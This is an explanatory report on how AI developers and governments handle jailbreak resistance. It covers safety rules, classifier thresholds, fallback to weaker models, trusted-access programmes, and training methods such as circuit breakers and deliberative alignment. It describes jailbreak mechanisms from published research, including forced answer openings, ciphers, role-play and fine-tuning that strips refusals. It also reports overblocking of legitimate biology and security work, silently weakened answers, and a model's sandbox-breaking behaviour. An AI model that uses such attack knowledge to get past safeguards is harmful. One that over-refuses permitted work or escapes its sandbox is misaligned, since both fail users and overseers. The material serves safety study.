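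Under this arrangement, Anthropic has pledged to give selected government partners early access to a model and its safeguards when the model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test both before a broad release. It has also pledged to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. CAISI's researchers have tested two versions of Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The pledges leave open what would happen if CAISI found a model's safeguards too weak.

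In practice the government has other means of pressure. In June it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, developers already face something like a licensing requirement with no published criteria. Anthropic has asked for a durable and transparent process, written into regulation and applied equally to every frontier developer.

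The White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements. In August, it invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation.

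The first deadlines followed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the government's task force and company leaders had agreed on dates for four central goals of the legally non-binding accord. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. These auditors would start work more than a year before the audits that Illinois requires. How much they can establish about jailbreaks will depend on the control standards, because auditors need criteria for assessing the companies.

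Britain also relies on companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models as a gap in British law. The report also identifies gaps in pre-release safety evidence, independent checks of companies' safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system.

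### Proposals to let governments block a release

American legislators have begun to draft powers that current law lacks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, which could remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois.

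By early December there were three more detailed bills, and none of them would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them on who would do the testing and against what standard:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or the public use them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.
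- The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE would change the most for jailbreaks, because developers would no longer set the standard or run the test themselves. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview.

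Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would shape the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable given who proposed the plan, but the bills in Congress include several of the same measures.

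An unsigned policy document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. The agencies would publish the levels, and the safeguards each requires, within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would test whether a model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft and misuse. The proposal would give developers a common measure in advance, which the company policies do not. But it does not say that examiners could stop a release, and the penalties it describes are for AI used in defence.

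The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | On resistance to jailbreaks | Who judges | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Classifiers at least as robust as its first set; a stricter standard recommended to the industry | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Disclosure in a risk report |
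| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | The company withholds the model |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary | A safety case that protections reduce the risk enough | Internal governance bodies | The safety case fails internal review |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Voluntary | Protections that bring a high risk down | Meta | Restricted access, or an end to development |
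| xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) | Voluntary | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI | The model misses xAI's own release criterion |
| California SB 53 | Binding | No set level; developers must follow their own framework | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No set level; developers must publish a framework | The state | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
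| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | No set level; annual independent audits | Outside auditors | State enforcement |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adversarial testing and reduction of systemic risks | European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure | The company, then the AI Office | The company must show compliance in another way |
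| CAISI testing | Voluntary | Tests of safeguards before release | CAISI | No fixed consequence |
| White House joint commitment | Voluntary | Independent audits and internal controls | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government-set safety standards | Government evaluators | Blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | No approval, so no release |
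| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations without binding federal standards | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | Government may block a dangerous model |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government may block risky training |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposed | Safeguards matched to a federal hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies | Civil penalties for concealment in defence work |

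## Deciding what to block and who may be exempt

Whether the standard comes from a company policy or a law, someone has to turn the harm it addresses into a rule that software can apply. "Prevent cyberattacks" is too vague for a classifier, which has to label requests while knowing little about who sent them. The developer has to choose which harms to guard against, which tasks count as part of each harm, how many harmless requests to block for safety, what users get when the system blocks a request, and whom to exempt. Fable 5 is a well-documented example because Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, and has revised its choices several times since.

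### Which harms to cover

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic chose the scientific and security fields because it thought a model this capable could substantially help attackers there. It included distillation because a rival could train a model with similar abilities on Fable 5's answers and release it without safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts. Each question in such a campaign may be ordinary, so the developer has to look for a pattern across many requests. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its product, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of this block is about safety.

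Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover scams, cheating in video games, web scraping or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and the company does not consider others harmful. It also doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, because it publishes those instructions.

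### Which tasks count as part of the harm

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table shows how the company wanted Fable 5's classifiers to treat each category in early July 2026, when the model returned after the export controls.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
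| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

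Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers much more than defenders, even some that defenders use. For example, security teams regularly practise evading detection, but Anthropic blocks it because it is so common in real attacks and can do so much damage.

Penetration testing is harder to categorize because a tester hired by a bank may send much the same prompts as a thief, and the classifier cannot check who has permission. Anthropic therefore blocked these prompts for both.

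Anthropic split the search for vulnerabilities between two categories according to difficulty. This follows from the idea of uplift, but it is awkward to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model. In September Anthropic relaxed the rule so that Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities, but it still cannot write exploits for them. Requests to scan compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model. Anthropic may have kept that restriction because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

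Even after this change, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative ones that "block most cyber work".

Such a list is harder to write for biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. At launch, the company blocked almost every biology question instead of trying to separate dangerous work from ordinary research.

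### How wide to make the safety margin

The developer has to decide how cautious the classifier should be with borderline requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. When the model returned in July, Anthropic also added a stricter classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this classifier blocks the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases.

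How many harmless conversations a margin flags for each attack it catches depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 95 malicious conversations and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are right, because there are so many harmless conversations that even 0.1% of them far outnumber the attacks.

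The developer can change the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the classifier flags a conversation. The other two rows below are also invented.

| Threshold | Malicious conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 80 | about 1,000 | about 7% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 95 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
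| Stricter (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 99 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |

Going from the looser threshold to the middle one catches 15 more malicious conversations and flags 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Going from the middle to the stricter one catches only four more and flags another 22,500 harmless conversations for each. That might be justified if the four were about starting a pandemic, but hardly if they were about defacing websites, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different harms.

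A better classifier can catch as many attacks with fewer false positives, and the developer can use some of that improvement to be more cautious. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

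### What happens to a blocked request

If more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong, as in the middle row, a service that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people. The response to one flag therefore has to be something an honest user can tolerate.

The simplest response is to refuse. In one OpenAI example, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The user may see a notice that the chat was flagged, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. This advice helps people whom the system has misunderstood, but attackers can follow it too.

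In the same example, the model may instead give a partial answer, declining to write the exploit but offering to help with something defensive, such as a program that checks whether a website runs a vulnerable version of React. That might be all a defender needs, but a penetration tester who has to prove that the flaw is exploitable would still need the exploit.

Fable 5 uses fallback. Anthropic argues that an answer from a capable older model is much better than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took over in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false positive rate. If the imaginary service above had a rate just under 5%, nearly 500,000 of its conversations each day would involve a fallback.

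Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model's response to the same request cannot do much harm. The developer has to check this separately for each field. Anthropic now falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, where it chose Opus 5 because it is less capable than Fable 5 and so less useful to a malicious user. But weaker models can still be used for harm, as the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using a Claude model from well before Opus 4.8.

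Anthropic also announced at Fable 5's launch that, for some requests related to developing frontier AI models, it would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions of this kind. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it. But an honest user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or the company weakened the answer, and so has no reason to complain about a false positive.

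### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic expected its biology block to frustrate people. But it estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. So it released the model with a crude block and refined the block afterwards.

Users complained that the safeguards reacted to harmless requests and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Constantin writes that the overblocking became a running joke. Users can lose more than a single answer when a session stops, because someone who left the model working on a long task may come back to find that it stopped early on.

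On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, help students learn biology and give doctors and nurses more support with clinical work. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic said this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

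Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied it to blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and could be true even if little changed for researchers. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no figure for the harmful requests that the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a more lenient threshold.

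Anthropic said that users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from the decision to allow vulnerability finding. This permitted some requests that the old classifier had blocked on purpose, so it reduced blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced blocks further. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the two cybersecurity reductions were comparable, cybersecurity blocks would be down to about a sixth of their earlier level, but Anthropic measured the reductions across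 different sets of products. Most biology research, penetration testing, and exploit writing remain blocked, so people who do this work professionally have gained the least from the updates.

### Who gets trusted access

When a developer cannot tell good users from bad ones by the wording of their requests, it can vet the users instead. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. At launch, Anthropic gave it to the cybersecurity partners who already had Mythos Preview. It also planned to let a small number of biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place. Limiting each exemption to one field means that someone who steals a biologist's password does not also get help with hacking.

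The biology plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic runs with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by September. At that time, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for biology or cybersecurity.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Project Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access. According to Anthropic, organisations that use Claude through its programming interface or an enterprise plan can apply for any level. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access. All three levels include Mythos models, but with different safeguards.

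OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels above the standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a system to test its security, and only organisations can apply. At both levels, some models refuse less often, but the newest ones are more restricted. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red users. An independent researcher can therefore apply for Anthropic's strongest model with somewhat looser safeguards, but cannot ordinarily get the same from OpenAI.

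OpenAI has a separate life sciences programme, open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

Vetted accounts are also worth stealing, and some of the attackers in Anthropic's threat report had used stolen access keys. To limit such misuse, OpenAI keeps the model's behaviour unchanged even after approval until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects and it is switched on for the request. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs its own approval, requests through the programming interface must also come from a network address OpenAI has approved. A thief with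 only the key therefore could not use the model, but the check does not stop an employee from misusing access from the office.

Anthropic gives more people some of the benefit of the unrestricted model without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. One of them, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with proposed fixes. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program, but they cannot ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit. A list of unpatched flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

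## Training the model to refuse

Once a developer has decided which requests to block, it can train the model itself to refuse them. This works well against people who ask directly.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, on 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The safety-trained version gave none, but jailbreaks exist because some people keep trying after the first refusal.

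### Examples, rewards and the training objective

The training usually has three steps:

1. The developer collects requests with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. People, or another AI system, rate the model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, because it can score far more answers than people can read.
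3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. To prevent this, the developer penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p₀ )

- x is a request and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
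- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, and E is the average over many requests and answers.
- p is the model in training, and p₀ is the same model before this step.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p's probabilities for different answers have moved from p₀'s.
- β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

The model that does best on this objective gives each answer the probability

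p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer starts at its old probability and moves up or down according to its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model answers a harmful request 60% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. If β is 0.2, the best model still gives the harmful answer about 1% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so about once in 15,000 times. The probability never reaches zero for any answer the starting model could give, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

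Training a model to refuse lowers the probability of harmful answers to requests like those the training covered. Someone who can ask thousands of times might still get a harmful answer by chance. Jailbreakers seldom need that much luck, because they choose what to ask, and a jailbreak is usually a request unlike those in the training.

### Why trained refusals fail

The two best-known explanations come from Wei and colleagues (2023), whose work Dhahbi and Thimmaraju summarise. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train one model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and attackers look for requests where these aims conflict. For example, a model that has learned to play characters faithfully may answer a harmful request when it is playing a character who would never refuse.

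The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns rare languages, ciphers and file formats from the huge body of text used in its first stage of training, but the safety examples are much less varied. It may understand a request in a cipher without having learned to refuse it in that form. Making the model larger does not solve either problem, and may make both worse if its safety training does not keep up.

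Qi and colleagues added a third explanation, that refusals depend too much on the first few words of an answer. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even the version without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers supplied the opening words. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot".

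The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token. Training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model looks very safe, but an attacker who can force the first token has a 90% chance of getting the rest. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

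Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model nearly always opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal, so the reward model almost never penalises the text that would have followed a different opening.

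Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 such examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off, sometimes after as many as 100 tokens, and turns into a refusal. They mixed these with harmless instructions to keep the model useful. After this training, forcing the first five tokens produced harmful answers in 2.8% of cases, and forcing the first 40 did so in 4.5%. The training helped less against an automated search for text that causes a jailbreak, which still succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same set of instructions, down from 36.5%.

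The same weakness helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers strongly limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of each answer, a similar attack left the rate at 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights.

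These experiments used a model from 2023, and newer models have had much more safety training. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

### Adversarial training and circuit breakers

In adversarial training, the developer finds jailbreaks that work, pairs them with the answers the model should have given, trains the model on the pairs and then looks for new attacks. This blocks known attacks, but the model may learn to recognise one kind of attack without becoming more resistant to others.

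Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this by training on harmful output instead of on attacks. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers reasoned that the model has to produce certain representations to write a harmful answer, however the attack is worded. Circuit breakers change those representations so that the model writes nonsense or a refusal instead.

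The training minimises

c₁ · max( 0, cos(a, a₀) ) + c₂ · ‖ b − b₀ ‖

Here a₀ is the original model's representation of a harmful text and a is the new model's. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the new representation away from the old one until the two are unrelated. The second term keeps the new representation of harmless text, b, close to the original, b₀. The weights c₁ and c₂ shift during training, which starts with the first term alone and ends with the two weighted equally. For models that already refuse, the researchers deleted the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers, so that the training acted on the representations of harmful text that a refusal would otherwise keep from forming.

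The table compares the methods on Mistral 7B, a small open model. It gives the percentage of harmful requests each version complied with and its score for ordinary conversation.

| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Automated search for a suffix (the attack used in the adversarial training) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
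| Another language model rewrites the request | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Attacker alters the numerical input directly | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| Conversation score (higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training worked very well against the attack used in training but badly against a language model that rewrote requests. The adversarially trained model was also clearly worse at conversation, though some of the difference may be because it had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Circuit breakers worked better on average, with almost no loss in conversational ability. On Llama 3 8B, they cut average compliance from 38.1% to 3.8%.

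The gains had limits even in the original tests. Llama 3 went from refusing 2.2% of harmless requests to refusing 6.2%. Protection was strongest for kinds of harm close to the training examples, so a developer still has to foresee the harms it wants to prevent. Zou and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not conversations that escalate gradually.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon challenged the claims of robustness. They point out that adversarial training is one of the few defences that have proved reliable over a decade, while many alternatives failed once other researchers tested them rigorously. That history is a good reason to treat the right-hand column as first-round test results. OpenAI has nonetheless applied the idea of looking inside the model to a product, adding classifiers to GPT-5.6 that read internal activations.

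### Reasoning over a written policy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to use those steps for safety. In the older methods, a written policy helps to produce ratings, but the model sees only the results and has to guess the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy:

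1. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A second model that can see the policy filters out bad examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts that remain and fine-tunes the model on them, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself.
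4. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, again with a reward model that can see the policy.

In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for help with hiding payments from the police and tells o1 to answer without showing the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick, recalls the rule and refuses. This directly addresses mismatched generalisation, because the model applies the rule to the decoded meaning of the request.

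The reported gains were large. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) lists scores on StrongREJECT, a test that combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks. The score counts only the 10% of jailbreaks that work best on each request, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought, scored 0.22, and o1 scored 0.88. But in the same paper, supervised fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score to 0.84, so a model can do well on this test without OpenAI's method.

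Results on open models were weaker under attack. *STAIR* (2025) compares such models with and without deliberative alignment on a similar scale from 0 to 1. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 improved from 0.56 to 0.98 on plain harmful requests, but only from 0.30 to 0.58 when another language model kept rewriting the request. Under the same attack, OpenO1's score rose only from 0.34 to 0.38.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from long deliberation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on long reasoning did. Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, is that attackers designed the test jailbreaks for models that did not reason about a policy, and would now design new ones for models that did. He thinks the method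 suits the narrow job of teaching a model its rules, but would be alarmed if a developer relied on it as the main way to align a more capable AI.

An early mistake in a reasoning model's chain of thought can carry through the rest of it. *AdvChain* (2025) applies adversarial training to the reasoning, using examples in which the model goes wrong and then corrects itself. In some, the model starts to doubt a harmless request and then recovers. The resulting models refused fewer harmless requests than conventionally trained ones, though the training slightly reduced performance elsewhere. For example, the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on a mathematics competition fell from 51.3% to 49.3%.

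### Helping within limits

A model that can only comply or refuse has to base that choice on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which had learned to make this choice. o3 gave full electrical details for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

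The researchers based the safety judgement on the model's answer instead of the user's request. Under their policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safer. If the user states a harmful intention outright, the model should refuse to give even general information.

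Reinforcement learning then uses a simple reward:

r = h × s

The reward is the product of helpfulness, h, and safety, s, which both run from 0 to 1. A detailed weapons recipe might have h = 1 but s = 0, so it scores 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, and score 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.6, so training favors it. This reward reduces the conflict between competing objectives, because the model can be helpful in some way whatever the request, but it does not remove the conflict. A slightly unsafe answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 would score 0.63, more than the safe overview, so whether training favors such answers depends heavily on how severely the grader marks small violations.

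OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and compared it with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the model trained with the old one. They found the new-method model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old-method model more helpful in 30%. The new-method model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

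GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Severity matters for release decisions because the worst answers matter more than the average one. But most of the prompts came from everyday use, not from experts trying to jailbreak the model, so the study is better evidence of improved handling of ambiguous requests than of resistance to jailbreaks.

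Later research has kept this approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Results on recent models

The clearest recent figure for a model's own refusals comes from OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits "new training techniques" for the improvement. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra holds up better over longer trajectories, where an attacker has more chances to get past the model's refusals.

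A cut of almost 80% in one generation is substantial, but the developer still needs other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than if the attempts were independent.

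Tests of slightly older systems suggest which weaknesses remain. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent 3,312 single-message attacks to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 22.6% succeeded. When they also gave weight to partial leaks, the figure rose to 52.7%. Some of those leaks may be intended, because training on safe completions teaches a model to give partial answers.

On the weighted measure, attacks that disguised a request's wording scored 13%, while those aimed at the checks on output scored 72 to 79%. The tests covered whole systems, so filters may partly explain the low figure. Still, it fits the idea that developers have made more progress against odd spellings and encodings than against plausible false stories. Reasoning over a policy helps a model decode a cipher, but it doesn't help the model check whether a user's story is true.

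### Training compared with outside filters

Training has an advantage over classifiers where the right response depends on context. The model reads the whole conversation and can give a partial answer, while a classifier usually has to allow or block. Training can also make refusals depend on who is asking, as with Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts. And because refusals are part of the model's weights, nobody can forget to switch them on, whereas Anthropic forgot to switch on its biology classifiers for its contractors.

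A model's training takes longer to change than a classifier. Anthropic added its stricter classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon report. Changing the model's own behaviour requires more training, then new tests of everything else the model does, because adjusting its refusals can affect its other abilities.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *STAR-S* (2026) compares safety methods on one reasoning model, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original model wrongly refused 12.9% of them. That rate rose to 21.7% with RealSafe-R1 and 32.9% with ZeroThink, but fell to 7.3% with SafeChain. A developer can often fix an overly strict classifier by changing its threshold, but may have to retrain a model that has learned to refuse too much.

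## Adding classifiers and monitoring around the model

A trained refusal depends on the judgement of the model the attacker is trying to mislead. Developers therefore put separate systems around the model. Some stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it, and others search usage records afterwards. Anthropic has described two generations of its blocking system in detail, including what they cost to run and how people got past them.

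### Turning written rules into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, called a constitution. The rules cover both forbidden content, such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and content the classifier should allow, such as school chemistry and lists of common medicines. In Anthropic's example, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. Without the rules on allowed content, the classifier blocks far too many harmless questions.

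The researchers turned the rules into two classifiers in four steps:

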